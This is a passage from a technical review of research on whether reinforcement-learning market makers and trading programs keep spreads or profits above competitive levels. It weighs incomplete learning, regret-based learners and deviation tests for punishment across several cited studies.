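If noise keeps programs from undercutting, noisier markets should have wider spreads. Standard theory often predicts the opposite. In the Glosten-Milgrom model, a purchase reveals less about the asset when clients' private valuations vary more, so the competitive spread narrows. In the slides for the French regulator, Colliard and colleagues report that the competitive half-spread falls from 2.00 to 0.47 as the standard deviation of those valuations, σ, rises from 1 to 7. Their programs instead quoted wider spreads as σ rose.

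They also compared markets with and without adverse selection. To remove it, they based each client's valuation on a separate random draw of the asset's value, independent of its actual value. The chance of a sale at any given ask stayed the same, but a sale no longer carried information, and the competitive half-spread fell to zero. The programs' quoted spreads narrowed by less than their costs fell, so they earned more per sale. Adverse selection therefore widened the quoted spread and shrank the markup. In the standard theory, the markup is zero in both cases.

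Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*, again give noise as the explanation. Informed clients buy more often when the asset is worth 4 and less often when it is worth 0, so a dealer asking 4.9 earns the small profit of 0.90 more often and the large one of 4.90 less often. They put the variance of the undercutter's profit at 1.78 with adverse selection and 2.93 without it.

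But the gain from undercutting changes along with the noise, and a program needs fewer tries to detect a larger gain. The next table shows both for an undercut from 5.0 to 4.9, again calculated from the simulation's parameters.

| Market | Gain | Variance | Tries needed | Programs' profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (σ = 5) | 0.29 | 1.8 | 85 | |
| More varied clients (σ = 7) | 0.39 | 2.5 | 66 | Higher than in the baseline |
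| No adverse selection | 0.42 | 2.9 | 65 | Higher than in the baseline |
| No adverse selection, asset worth −2 or 6 | 0.48 | 7.2 | 127 | Higher than in the row above |

The last two rows fit the explanation well. Without adverse selection, the competitive half-spread is zero however volatile the asset is. Greater volatility mostly adds noise, the number of tries roughly doubles, and the programs' spreads widen.

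The other two comparisons fit less well. More varied clients and the removal of adverse selection both make profits noisier, but they also raise the gain from undercutting by enough that undercutting from 5.0 should be easier to learn. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is larger without adverse selection, and they infer from their results that the variance matters more. That is possible, because a program with a constant learning rate does not simply average its past profits, but the simulations support this part of the explanation only indirectly.

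When clients are more varied, some of the widening could also come from their lower sensitivity to price. The joint-profit ask rises from about 6.5 to about 7.8 as σ goes from 5 to 7. Programs that begin by experimenting against a randomly quoting rival will therefore find higher asks profitable and may start their descent from a higher point.

Carole Gresse, who discussed the work of Colliard and colleagues at the regulator's 2024 meeting, noted that their results partly resemble the effects of inventory risk. Dealers who worry about inventory also widen their spreads when demand or the asset's value becomes more volatile. The simulated programs produce a similar pattern without inventory costs, so an analyst studying real prices could easily mistake poor learning for compensation for risk, or the reverse.

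Another experiment varied how often the programs could practise. Two clients arrived in turn before the asset's value became known, and each program kept separate estimates for the second client for each possible outcome with the first. If the first client bought, competitive dealers would raise their ask from 2.8 to 3.4, because the purchase suggests that the asset is worth more. The programs raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80.

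At an ask of 4.80, only about 30% of first clients buy, and the programs divided those cases into three, depending on whether they had made the whole sale, half of it or none. They therefore had far less practice at pricing after a sale than at pricing for the first client, and the markup was larger, as incomplete learning would predict. However, this experiment is less clean than the main one, because a program that made no sale when the client bought had lost to a lower ask and could in principle respond to that undercut for one round.

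Colliard and colleagues use the same balance of gain, noise and practice to explain how spreads respond to new dealers and a smaller tick size. But they say the programs respond unevenly to sudden changes in volatility because a program keeps revising the estimate for its current price after it has stopped exploring.

### Collusion by mistake

Earlier researchers had also found high prices among programs that could not punish. Colliard and colleagues cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, as well as Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who called this "collusion by mistake", although it is not collusion under the stricter definition. In those earlier models, a given set of prices always produces the same profits, so only the rivals' changing behaviour can mislead a program. Colliard and colleagues add random variation in clients and asset values, which real dealers also face.

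Game theorists call this kind of outcome a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Colliard and colleagues take from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Each player does what seems best given its beliefs, which are correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it never takes. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no untried action can be more profitable.

Two programs that quote an ask of 5.0 come close to this description. Each correctly estimates that it earns 0.30 from that ask. Each may also estimate that it would earn 0.10 from an ask of 4.9 and be off by 0.49, but since it doesn't quote 4.9, it gets no data that would reveal or correct the error.

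The fit isn't exact, because the programs never settle permanently on one price. At a constant learning rate, a long enough series of clients who don't buy can always push the estimate for the current price below the estimate for some other price, and the program then switches. Colliard and colleagues prove that the estimates cannot converge to fixed values. The distribution of prices across runs does settle, and was statistically indistinguishable between the 500,000th client and the millionth.

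In the first version of the paper, from October 2022, Colliard and colleagues also ran a single program with no competitor. It did not reliably find the monopoly price, and its average quote was lower. A program without a rival has nobody to collude with or undercut, so this shortfall must come from poor learning. Poor learning therefore doesn't always raise prices.

### Longer training and better programs

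An obvious objection is that a trading firm would train its program for longer and design it better. A slower decline in exploration could help, but adding clients alone would not, because almost no quotes are random by the 50,000th client and prices don't change after that.

Colliard and colleagues tested nine combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. When exploration declines most slowly, each price gets about 1,430 random tries, sixteen times as many as in the baseline. The average final ask was then 4.11, substantially lower than the 5.03 for the baseline settings in the same set of runs, but still well above the equilibrium of 2.8. Across the nine combinations, the average final ask ranged from 4.00 to 5.73 when both programs used the same settings. When they used different settings, it never fell below 3.86.

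The constant learning rate may explain why extra exploration has so little effect. At a rate of 0.01, old results lose weight, and an estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average of about 200 tries. By the earlier calculation, detecting the gain from undercutting takes 171 tries at 4.0 and 456 at 3.5, so this precision is enough at 4.0 but not at 3.5. An average of 4.11 is therefore about what one would expect.

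Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 made the estimates much noisier, but it lowered the average ask at the baseline exploration speed by almost a full point, to 4.15. This is probably because noisy estimates make a program abandon its current price more often and try other prices again. Noise in the estimates can therefore sometimes serve as exploration, so more noise does not always widen spreads.

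The most successful change was to let the programs explore forever, with a random quote for at least one client in twenty, and to replace the constant learning rate with a plain average of all past profits. Prices became much more competitive. This supports the incomplete-learning view, because the programs still had no memory and only how they explored and learned had changed. But Colliard and colleagues changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

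Such a program might not be practical. Random quotes cost money for as long as they continue, and markets change before a slow program can finish learning. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, says that the programs could need billions of trades to become more competitive. At one client per second, day and night, a billion clients would take almost 32 years.

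A firm could instead train its program in a simulator, where trading with clients costs nothing. Real firms have partial knowledge of how clients behave and how asset values vary, so they could build a rough simulator that rules out many bad prices before the program trades with real clients. An accurate simulator would require complete knowledge, and a firm that had it could calculate the competitive price without Q-learning.

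At a workshop in March 2025, the economist Liyan Yang raised a related problem in *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”* (Yang 2025). Yang pointed out that a person who understood the simulated market would always beat the programs, so it is unclear why anyone would use them. Yang also warned that Q-learning can depend on its starting point and get stuck at a price that is better only than the prices next to it, and suggested letting programs gradually try prices outside their original list. Colliard and colleagues do not claim that real market-making algorithms behave like theirs, and they note that firms disclose little about how their algorithms work.

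In one experiment by Colliard and colleagues, a better-informed competitor raised prices. They used a smaller market with whole-number asks from 2 to 8 and a competitive equilibrium of 3. Two learning programs settled on 4. They then replaced one program with a dealer that knew the expected profit at every price and could see its rival's ask. When this dealer chose the most profitable ask for each client in turn, it took almost all the business after about 10,000 clients.

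The dealer earned even more by keeping the program's ask high. It usually asked 7 and took the sale while the program asked 8. Occasionally it matched the program's 8 and shared the sale, just often enough that the program kept rating 8 as its best price. In 988 of 1,000 runs, the dealer was asking 7 at the end, and clients paid far more than when both dealers were learning programs.

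## The view that well-designed learners compete spreads away

A basic Q-learning program learns only from the quotes it makes. Guarino and colleagues attribute wide spreads to design choices like this one and show that a simple change brings quotes close to the competitive price.

### Why basic programs retreat to quotes that cannot lose

They use the market from the worked example, where the asset is worth 98 or 102 and the competitive quotes are 100.6 and 99.4. Two Q-learning programs, each with a learning rate of 0.1, quote prices to a million traders, one at a time, and observe the asset's value after each trader. Exploration declines slowly enough for each program to try every price at random about 352 times, roughly four times as often as in Colliard and colleagues' baseline.

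The best ask ended at exactly 102 in 964 of 1,000 runs and higher in the rest. The best bid ended at 98 in 974 runs and lower in the rest. At these quotes, a market maker can never lose and informed traders cannot gain, because the ask is at least the asset's highest possible value and the bid is at most its lowest. The programs still earn money only because the model's uninformed traders accept any price. If those traders could also refuse, trading might stop.

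The programs end up there because of bad luck that they never get the chance to correct. Suppose a program asks 101 and its rival asks more. There are three possible outcomes with each arriving trader:

- 32.5% of traders buy when the asset is worth 102, and the program loses 1.00.
- 17.5% buy when it is worth 98, and the program gains 3.00.
- The other half don't buy, and the program earns nothing on its ask.

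The average profit at 101 is 0.20 per arrival, so 101 is a good price. Suppose the program's estimate is exactly 0.20. Two losses in a row would lower it to 0.08 and then to −0.03, and there is an 11% chance that the next two traders will both cause losses.

Once exploration has died out, the program will not quote 101 again while any other ask has an estimate of zero or more. Asks of 102 and above never lose money, so their estimates stay at zero or more if they start there. One sufficiently bad run can therefore make the program drop a profitable ask below 102 for good. Guarino and colleagues prove that with a constant learning rate and no exploration, the programs eventually abandon every ask below 102.

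A lower learning rate makes such runs rarer. At 0.01, the same estimate turns negative only after 19 straight losses or a longer, mixed run of bad results. The average final ask at that rate was 101.76. At 0.001, the programs learned too slowly and finished at 102.28.

This failure can occur with only one learner. When Guarino and colleagues replaced one program with a market maker that always asked 101 and bid 99, the remaining program could have won all the buyers by asking 100.95. Instead, it settled on asks above 101 and stopped selling. Colliard and colleagues' program did learn to undercut a dealer that always asked 5.0. One likely reason is that their asset is never worth more than 4, so an ask of 4.9 cannot lose money and bad luck cannot push the program's estimate of the profit from that ask below zero. They also used a lower learning rate.

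Loss avoidance may also explain part of Colliard and colleagues' main result. An ask of 4 or more cannot lose money in their market, and the average final ask never fell below 4 when both programs used the same settings. Both explanations depend on noisy profits, but loss avoidance more specifically predicts that asks will stop falling near the asset's highest possible value.

Permanent exploration helped less than the average quotes suggest. When Guarino and colleagues made at least 5% of quotes random, the average best ask was 101.94, compared with 101.37 at 20% and 100.92 at 50%. They note that part of this decline is mechanical, because random asks are often below 102. The mechanical part is large. If both programs still preferred 102, random quotes alone would lower the average best ask to about 101.9 with a 5% floor and 101.2 with a 50% floor. The 5% floor therefore seems to have had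 almost no effect on what the programs learned.

In one experiment, Colliard and colleagues made prices much more competitive by combining permanent exploration with a plain average of past profits. The averaging was probably essential. As experience grows, each new result changes the average less, so a short run of losses can no longer make a well-tested price look bad.

### Learning from quotes that the program did not make

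Somebody who buys at 101 would also have bought at 100.90. The basic program makes no use of this, and Guarino and colleagues' improved version does. It also sees the best ask and bid in the market. They call the method counterfactual updating, and for asks it works as follows:

- If the program makes a sale, it updates the estimates for its own ask and for every lower ask, using the profit that each would have brought.
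- If a rival makes the sale, the program updates every ask below the rival's as though it had won the sale itself, and every ask above the rival's with a profit of zero.
- If nobody buys, it updates the best ask and all higher ones with a profit of zero and leaves the lower ones alone.

Suppose the program asks 101.20, its rival sells at 101, and the asset turns out to be worth 98. The program earns nothing, but it can work out that asking 100.95 would have earned 2.95. In the main simulations, hypothetical profits are multiplied by 0.6, so the program records a profit of 1.77 for that price.

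With the other settings unchanged, the average ask and bid reached about 100.7 and 99.3 by the 100,000th trader and stayed there. These quotes are almost fully competitive, because asks of 100.60, 100.65 and 100.70 are all equilibria when the tick is 0.05. The improved program also learned to undercut the market maker with fixed quotes of 101 and 99.

Unlucky runs still occur, but an estimate that has turned negative can now recover, because any sale in the market updates the estimates for all lower asks, including those the program has stopped quoting. As long as the market ask is above the competitive price, a slightly lower ask would have won the whole sale at a profit, so its estimate overtakes that of the current ask.

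Guarino and colleagues prove that quotes converge to competitive levels without exploration as the price grid becomes continuous. The proof requires a learning rate that falls over time, slowly enough that learning never stops but fast enough that the noise averages out. It also requires a weight above 0.5 on hypothetical profits. Undercutting a tied rival doubles a market maker's profit, so with a weight below 0.5, the undercut would look worse than the tie.

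As described, the rule also slightly favours low asks. The estimate for the current ask falls whenever nobody buys, while the estimates for lower asks change only when somebody does. A program that made every sale at 101 would correctly estimate a profit of 0.20 per arrival from that ask, but it would estimate 0.21 for an ask of 100.95, which would actually earn 0.175. The proof assumes that the estimates for lower asks also fall when nobody buys. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the competitive quotes, because the average ask still fell to 100.86 in a variant where no ask estimates change unless somebody buys.

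A more practical limitation is that the program needs to know the winning price. A dealer that doesn't see this price after losing a request for quote cannot tell which lower asks would have won. It could still learn from its own sales, but it makes few sales if its quotes are too wide.

### Learners without regret

Onger and Foscari reach a similar conclusion for market makers that see only their own profits, provided the learning method has no internal regret. Internal regret is how much more a program would have earned if, every time it made a particular quote, it had made the same alternative quote instead. A method has no internal regret if the average gain from every such swap shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

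Their convergence result rests on these assumptions:

- Two market makers choose bids and asks from a price grid, though the argument extends to any fixed number.
- A single trader knows the asset's value and always trades, choosing to buy or sell by the midpoint rule described earlier.
- The value is a fresh draw each round from the same continuous distribution, which covers a bounded range without gaps.
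- When the midpoint rises, the zero-profit bid and ask together rise at most twice as fast.

Under these conditions, market prices averaged over time come close to the range of competitive equilibrium prices, and the remaining gap shrinks to zero as the tick size does. Individual quotes can still fall outside that range. The result also doesn't establish how long learning takes, and a finer grid gives the programs more to learn. With prices between 0 and 1, a tick of 0.1 allows 66 combinations of bid and ask, while a tick of 0.01 allows 5,151.

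In Onger and Foscari's simulations, quotes moved towards competitive quotes as the tick shrank, though not steadily. With a tick of 0.1, the learned spread stayed above the theoretical one even after 1.5 million rounds. The coarse grid could account for some of this gap, because the competitive half-spread is about 0.08, less than one tick, if the asset's value has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The kind of regret matters. Many standard methods guarantee only low external regret, which means that no single price, used all the time, would have earned much more than the prices the method chose. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two sellers can satisfy this condition while charging prices as high as they like. The proof uses a market for ordinary goods in which one customer per period always buys from one of the two sellers, usually the cheaper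 one. Costs are zero and the Nash price is 2.

Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 99% of periods and 990 in the other 1%, always at the same time. Each earns 9.90 per period on average, half of it from the rare high price. A seller that always charged 8 would earn about 7.1. One that always charged slightly less than 990 would sell almost nothing when the other charges 10, and would earn about 9.8. No single price earns more than the pattern, so neither seller has external regret. But in the periods when both charge 10, each earns 5 and could earn 7 by charging 8. This is internal regret, so a method that eliminates it would not keep following the pattern.

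Nisan and Zerah then define a broader class of methods that cannot sustain such prices. A *domination-avoiding* learner eventually rarely uses any price that has done worse than some other price in nearly every past period. When two such learners compete, they first abandon the highest prices, which are always worse than somewhat lower ones. The next-highest prices then become worse than the alternatives, and the process continues until nearly all the prices they set are within two grid steps of the Nash price.

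The class of domination-avoiding learners includes every method without internal regret and several common methods that guarantee only low external regret. Two of these methods reached the Nash price in simulations of Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. A method that remembers past prices also belongs to the class if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each remembered situation. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion among Calvano and colleagues' programs to the weight those programs place on future profit. Such a program can accept less profit now to avoid a price war later, which a domination-avoiding learner cannot do.

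This explanation doesn't cover the memoryless programs that Colliard and colleagues and Guarino and colleagues studied, which fail to undercut because their estimates are wrong. The theorem is also hard to apply directly to market making, where an undercut that is profitable on average often does no better in a given round. If nobody buys, both asks earn nothing, and if the asset is worth 102, a sale at 100.95 loses more than a sale at 101. Onger and Foscari's result uses average profits, so it gives stronger support for competitive market making.

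### A test with trained market makers

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, tested neural-network programs and found no evidence of collusion. They first trained an adversary, which doesn't trade but makes the market harder by changing volatility and order flow. They then trained Agent A to earn a profit under those conditions while limiting its inventory. Finally, they trained three other agents, each against the finished Agent A: B1 maximises its own profit, B2 minimises its opponent's, and B* learns how much weight to give each goal.

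The next table gives the average half-spread and profit of each agent, alone and in pairs.

| Agents in the market | Half-spreads | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.48 | 506 |
| B1 alone | 2.10 | 437 |
| A and B1 | 2.49 and 2.13 | 193 and 275 |
| B1 and B1 | 2.12 and 2.12 | 219 and 223 |
| A and B2 | 2.52 and 1.48 | 81 and 261 |
| B1 and B2 | 2.17 and 1.48 | 105 and 234 |
| A and B* | 2.53 and 2.10 | 172 and 285 |
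| B1 and B* | 2.15 and 2.13 | 215 and 219 |

Wang and colleagues looked for coordination by measuring how far apart the agents' quotes were, how often the quotes nearly matched, how often both agents traded at once, and how far their inventories diverged. A and B1 quoted differently, held different inventories and divided the trades unevenly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as independent competition and suggest that the agents could not collude because the asset's price moves independently of their quotes.

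These measures cannot settle the question. Market makers can keep spreads wide without quoting the same prices, and they can widen the spread around an outside asset price. The test compares the results with those of agents trading alone, not with a competitive spread. Each agent's strategy was also fixed before pairing, so the test doesn't show what happens when both agents keep learning.

The profit-seeking agents did not narrow their quotes when they faced a rival. The average spread was lower with A and B1 together than with A alone, but only because the average now included B1's tighter quotes. Two copies of B1 together earned about as much as one copy alone. B2, whose only goal was to hurt B1, earned slightly more against B1 than a second copy of B1 did, which suggests that B1 was passing up a profitable undercut. The agents could not observe each other, so this isn't evidence that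 they punished undercutting. But the results only weakly support the view that profit-seeking learners compete spreads away, because the clearest narrowing came from an agent with a different goal.

### When only one side minimises regret

The theorems about regret assume that every market maker uses a suitable method. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines what can happen when only one of two sellers does. That seller, the learner, commits to any method with no external regret, which includes methods with no internal regret. The other seller, the optimiser, then chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that learner. This policy can be as simple as drawing every price from one fixed distribution, which cannot threaten the learner because it never reacts to the learner's prices.

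This can keep prices high. Suppose costs are zero, the customer will pay at most 1, and the lower price wins the sale. The optimiser draws its price at random so that, for any *p* between 0.37 and 1, the price is at least *p* with probability 0.37/*p*. The learner then earns about 0.37 per period on average at any price in that range, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser then has the lower price in about 63% of periods and also earns about 0.37 per period on average. The customer pays about 0.74 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

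The learner has no regret, because cutting its price would not raise its profit. The optimiser has internal regret, because whenever it charges 0.50, it could have charged almost 1 and still won the sale. But if it always charged almost 1, the learner would discover that undercutting raises its profit, and prices would fall. The optimiser's low prices prevent this by removing the gain from undercutting.

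Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly profit in such cases, even if the optimiser does no better than random pricing would. If the learner has no internal regret, there is also a pair of strategies where neither seller can gain by switching to any other algorithm. High prices can therefore last even when neither firm makes threats or chooses its algorithm badly, which challenges the usual distinction between collusion and a failure to optimise.

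Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that prices cannot stay high if *both* sellers have no calibrated regret, a measure closely related to internal regret. They add that an audit of each seller would catch one that was manipulating the other. The two results are compatible. One competitive learner is not enough to make a market competitive, and a sophisticated rival may profit more from steering the learner than from undercutting it. The informed dealer in Colliard and colleagues' experiment steered a simple program in much the same way when it kept the program's ask at 8.

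### Would firms choose competitive learners?

A firm can profit by adopting a better-designed program alone, but it gains less if its rivals adopt one too. In Guarino and colleagues' market, two basic programs that both quote an ask price of 102 earn 0.35 each per arriving trader on that side. If one firm switches to counterfactual updating and quotes 101.95 while the other stays at 102, the firm that switched earns about 0.68. If both switch and quote 100.70, each earns about 0.03.

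This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains by upgrading, whether or not its rival does, but both earn far more if neither upgrades than if both do. A firm will upgrade if it expects to keep its advantage for a long time, but may not if it expects its rival to copy the improvement within weeks. In that case, spreads could stay wide because the people who choose the software tacitly collude, even though the programs themselves cannot.

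Firms also have little reason to keep their programs exploring permanently. A basic program facing a rival that asks 102 loses about 4% of its profit from selling if it makes one quote in twenty at random. In Guarino and colleagues' simulations, programs learned almost nothing from that much exploration. If it did teach every program to undercut, clients would get most of the benefit.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) directly study the choice of algorithm in a pricing game for ordinary goods, like that of Calvano and colleagues. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and grouped the resulting strategies by how well they had colluded with their training partners and how well they withstood an opponent that tried to exploit them. Each firm then chose either a group and a learning rate or a program that started from scratch, and played an unfamiliar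 opponent for 10,000 rounds, which would take about three months if prices changed every 15 minutes.

Two firms that each had a unit cost of 1 still colluded when they chose their strategies rationally. In one equilibrium, both chose strategies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and combined them with fast learning, which gave a profit index of about 0.7. In another, they mixed these with more robust strategies, and the index was about 0.5. Programs that started from scratch reached about 0.65 against each other, but most of the trained strategies could exploit them, so a firm had no reason to choose one.

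Collusion was weaker when both firms had a cost of 0.8, and it did not last when one had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. With unequal costs, the low-cost firm mostly chose a slow-learning strategy that had produced little collusion in training. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with a larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same algorithm settings. Collusion also declined when firms started with pessimistic profit estimates or had less time to adapt.

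These results suggest that firms with similar costs might knowingly deploy programs that collude, while firms with different costs would have more reason to compete. However, Luo and colleagues let firms choose only among versions of Q-learning, not counterfactual updating, so the study leaves open whether a firm would give up a collusive program for one designed to undercut it.

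## Whether the algorithms punish a rival that undercuts

A program designed to undercut gains its owner little if rival programs respond with a price war. Rivals do respond this way under the coordination view, but not under the incomplete-learning view. Deviation tests, like the one Calvano and colleagues ran on pricing programs, provide direct evidence on this disagreement.

### What a program needs before it can punish

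Punishment deters only a program that gives weight to future profit. A program can punish an undercut only if the undercut changes its input. Calvano and colleagues' programs took the rival's last price as an input. Colliard and colleagues' dealers had no memory and took no input, so they could not punish an undercut.

A dealer answering requests for quote could remember its own sales instead, but sales are a poor guide to a rival's price. Suppose both dealers in Colliard and colleagues' market ask 5.0. About 70% of clients don't buy, and the dealers split each sale to the other 30%. If one dealer cuts its ask to 4.9, the other makes no sales. But even when nobody has undercut it, a dealer has about a 4% chance of making no sales to nine clients in a row. A dealer that remembered only its last client could not tell an undercut from an uninterested client. On an order book, it could see the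 undercut directly.

### How a deviation test can mislead

A rival that ignores a small price cut may still respond to a larger one, so a test for punishment should force undercuts of different sizes. A response deters undercutting only if the undercutter loses more from it than it gained from the cut. Even then, something other than the threat of punishment may be keeping prices high. Researchers can check this by retraining the algorithms without the information they need to punish and seeing whether prices fall.

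It also matters whether the programs keep learning during the test. The economists Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that when programs learn at the same time, their estimates can become linked, and this can sustain high prices without threats. The prisoner's dilemma in Han's study, where two market makers each choose a half-spread of 0.8 or 0.41, can illustrate this.

Suppose both programs use memoryless Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, always play the quote with the higher estimate, and start with estimates of 0.30 for the wide quote and 0.41 for the narrow one. Both quote narrow and earn only 0.205, so their estimates for that quote fall. After eight periods, those estimates reach 0.293 and both programs switch to the wide quote together. Each then earns 0.40 and keeps quoting wide. Undercutting would earn 0.41, but neither program does it because its estimate for the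 narrow quote is still 0.293, based on periods when its rival was quoting narrow too.

Once the estimates for the wide quote have reached 0.40, an experimenter forces one program to undercut for four periods. The other program earns nothing in the first three, which lowers its estimate for the wide quote to 0.292, so it switches to the narrow quote in the fourth. It earns 0.205 in that period, which lowers its estimate for the narrow quote to 0.284, so it returns to the wide quote in the fifth. On a chart, this would look like punishment followed by forgiveness, although the program has no record of what its rival did. If the experimenter had stopped all learning before the test, the other program would have kept quoting wide throughout.

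Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, summarise a similar argument by the economist Xavier Lambin. He argues that programs that explore at the same time and adjust slowly can produce both high prices and apparent punishment, without one causing the other. This explanation also fits an experiment by Colliard and colleagues, in which a program learned to undercut a rival whose quote was fixed, but not a rival that was also learning.

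### Speculators that punish and speculators that misjudge

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both punishment and misjudgement in one model. Their learning programs are speculators, not market makers. In each period, two speculators find out what a short-lived asset is worth, such as an option about to expire, and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's average value and sells more when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders and sets the price.

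The speculators profit from the gap between price and value, which their own orders narrow. Together they would earn the most if both limited their trading, but each gains by trading more while the other holds back. Aggressive trading is therefore the equivalent of undercutting among dealers. In the main setting, the model's formulas imply that competing speculators would each earn about 49 per period, and cartel members about 55 each.

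The speculators use Q-learning with a short memory. Each sees the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Each session continued until no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

| Investors who ignore news | Standard deviation of noise trading | Profit per speculator | What keeps profit high |
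|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | About 54 | Punishment |
| Many | 100 | About 54 | Learning bias |
| Few | 2 | About 0.54 | Learning bias |

In the first of these markets, the profit index was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. To look for punishment, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order that moved the price against the speculators. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order did not change what the speculators did next. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both speculators traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts for all three sizes, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that.

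This is how a *price-trigger strategy* works, an idea from the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter. Each participant holds back until the price crosses a threshold, then competes hard for a while. No speculator had traded aggressively in this experiment, but each observes only the price, so it responds to a burst of noise trading as it would to a rival's aggression.

Dou and colleagues then forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period, in which it gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from what the speculators could see, the speculators no longer learned to punish, and the profit index fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than the forced deviation because it links the extra profit to the information that punishment requires. It also counts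 against linked learning as the explanation in this market, since that needs no memory of prices.

With heavy noise trading, the speculators earned about as much, but the rival did not respond to the forced deviation, and the speculator that had deviated went straight back to its usual orders. Dou and colleagues found the same lack of response when few investors ignored news, whether noise trading was light or heavy. The market maker's price then depends mainly on what orders reveal about the asset's value. Speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so noise dominates the price even when there is little of it.

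Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits in these markets to a bias against aggressive trading. When noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a speculator, the price jumps and the speculator can lose heavily, especially on a large order. The speculator then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, much as Guarino and colleagues' market makers abandon profitable asks after bad luck.

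The bias persisted even though the algorithms explored far more than those in the market-making studies. Each order size got about 1.3 million random tries, compared with about 90 for each price in Colliard and colleagues' baseline. However, the 1.3 million tries were spread over 3,100 possible combinations of past price and asset values, so each size was tried about 430 times per combination. In a 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues emphasised that the speculators must all share the bias, with none using a better algorithm to gain an edge.

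More noise trading should lower profits that depend on punishment and raise profits that come from the learning bias. As noise trading increased from a very low level, the profit index first fell, because the price became a worse guide to the rival's orders, and later rose as the learning bias grew. Punishment was the main mechanism up to a noise-trading standard deviation of about 3, and the learning bias was the main mechanism from about 20.

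The model's formulas imply that a speculator's average order is more than 100 units, so the algorithms punished a rival only when noise trading was no more than a few percent of that. This condition is demanding, since informed orders and noise orders have the same standard deviation in Albert Kyle's classic model, which Dou and colleagues extend.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling either result "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement and the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, requiring profits above the competitive level and the option to gain briefly at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition. Under that definition,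 only the speculators that punish are tacitly colluding.

### Two traders selling the same asset

Researchers have also looked for punishment among programs that sell a large holding in small pieces, a task called optimal execution. In Lillo and Macrì's version, which first appeared in 2024, two programs each sell 100 shares over ten steps, from a starting price of $10. Every share sold lowers the price by a tenth of a cent for both programs for the rest of the game. A program also gets a temporarily worse price when it sells many shares at once.

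The two programs' combined cost is lowest if each sells ten shares per step. But each gains by selling early, before the other's sales push the price down. In the Nash equilibrium, each sells about 19 shares in the first step and 4 in the last. The Nash pace costs each program only slightly more in the underlying model, about $11.22 to sell a holding worth $1,000, compared with $11.00 at the even pace.

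Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of programs at each of three noise levels, using a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Each program receives the time step, its own remaining shares and the latest price. When there is almost no noise, the rival's sales can be calculated from these inputs. For example, if a program has sold 10 shares and the price is 3 cents lower, its rival has sold 20.

With almost no noise, most pairs had average costs below the Nash level for both programs. At the two higher noise levels, about half did, and in most of the other pairs one program sold quickly at the other's expense. In the noisiest market, a typical random price move in one step was as large as the lasting effect of selling ten shares. The programs could therefore learn little about their rivals from the price, so punishment is unlikely to explain the low costs there.

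Two further experiments point towards simultaneous learning as the cause. A program facing a seller that followed a fixed Nash schedule learned the Nash schedule too, so it could find the best response to an unchanging rival. When both programs learned together but explored around the Nash schedule, they still moved towards the even pace, so their starting point doesn't explain the result. Lillo and Macrì did not run a deviation test and concluded that they could not call the behaviour tacit collusion in the sense of reward and punishment.

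Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, ran such a test in October 2026 on a similar game. Each of their programs uses a neural network that processes every price and all of the program's own trades since the sale began. Their earlier study had found that access to this history made costs below the Nash level more common and more persistent. For the new test, they trained ten pairs for 40,000 sales each, and both programs in every pair had costs below the Nash level.

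To find a profitable deviation, they trained a new program against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. They then stopped all learning, forced one program in each original pair to copy the new program's first trade, and let both continue with their learned strategies. The rival sold more than usual in steps two to five, which lowered the price while the deviating program still had shares to sell. The rival's reaction cost the deviating program more than it would have gained without that reaction, in every pair and whichever program deviated.

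The algorithms clearly pass this test. Learning had stopped, so linked estimates cannot explain the reaction, although they could in the earlier example with two market makers. However, the rival's sales changed by at most about a tenth of a share per step, in a market with practically no random price movement. At Lillo and Macrì's middle noise level, a typical random price move in one step is as large as the effect of selling a whole share, so a reaction to such a small change would be hard to learn. Koulouris and Campajola leave stronger noise to future work.

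Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than it looks:

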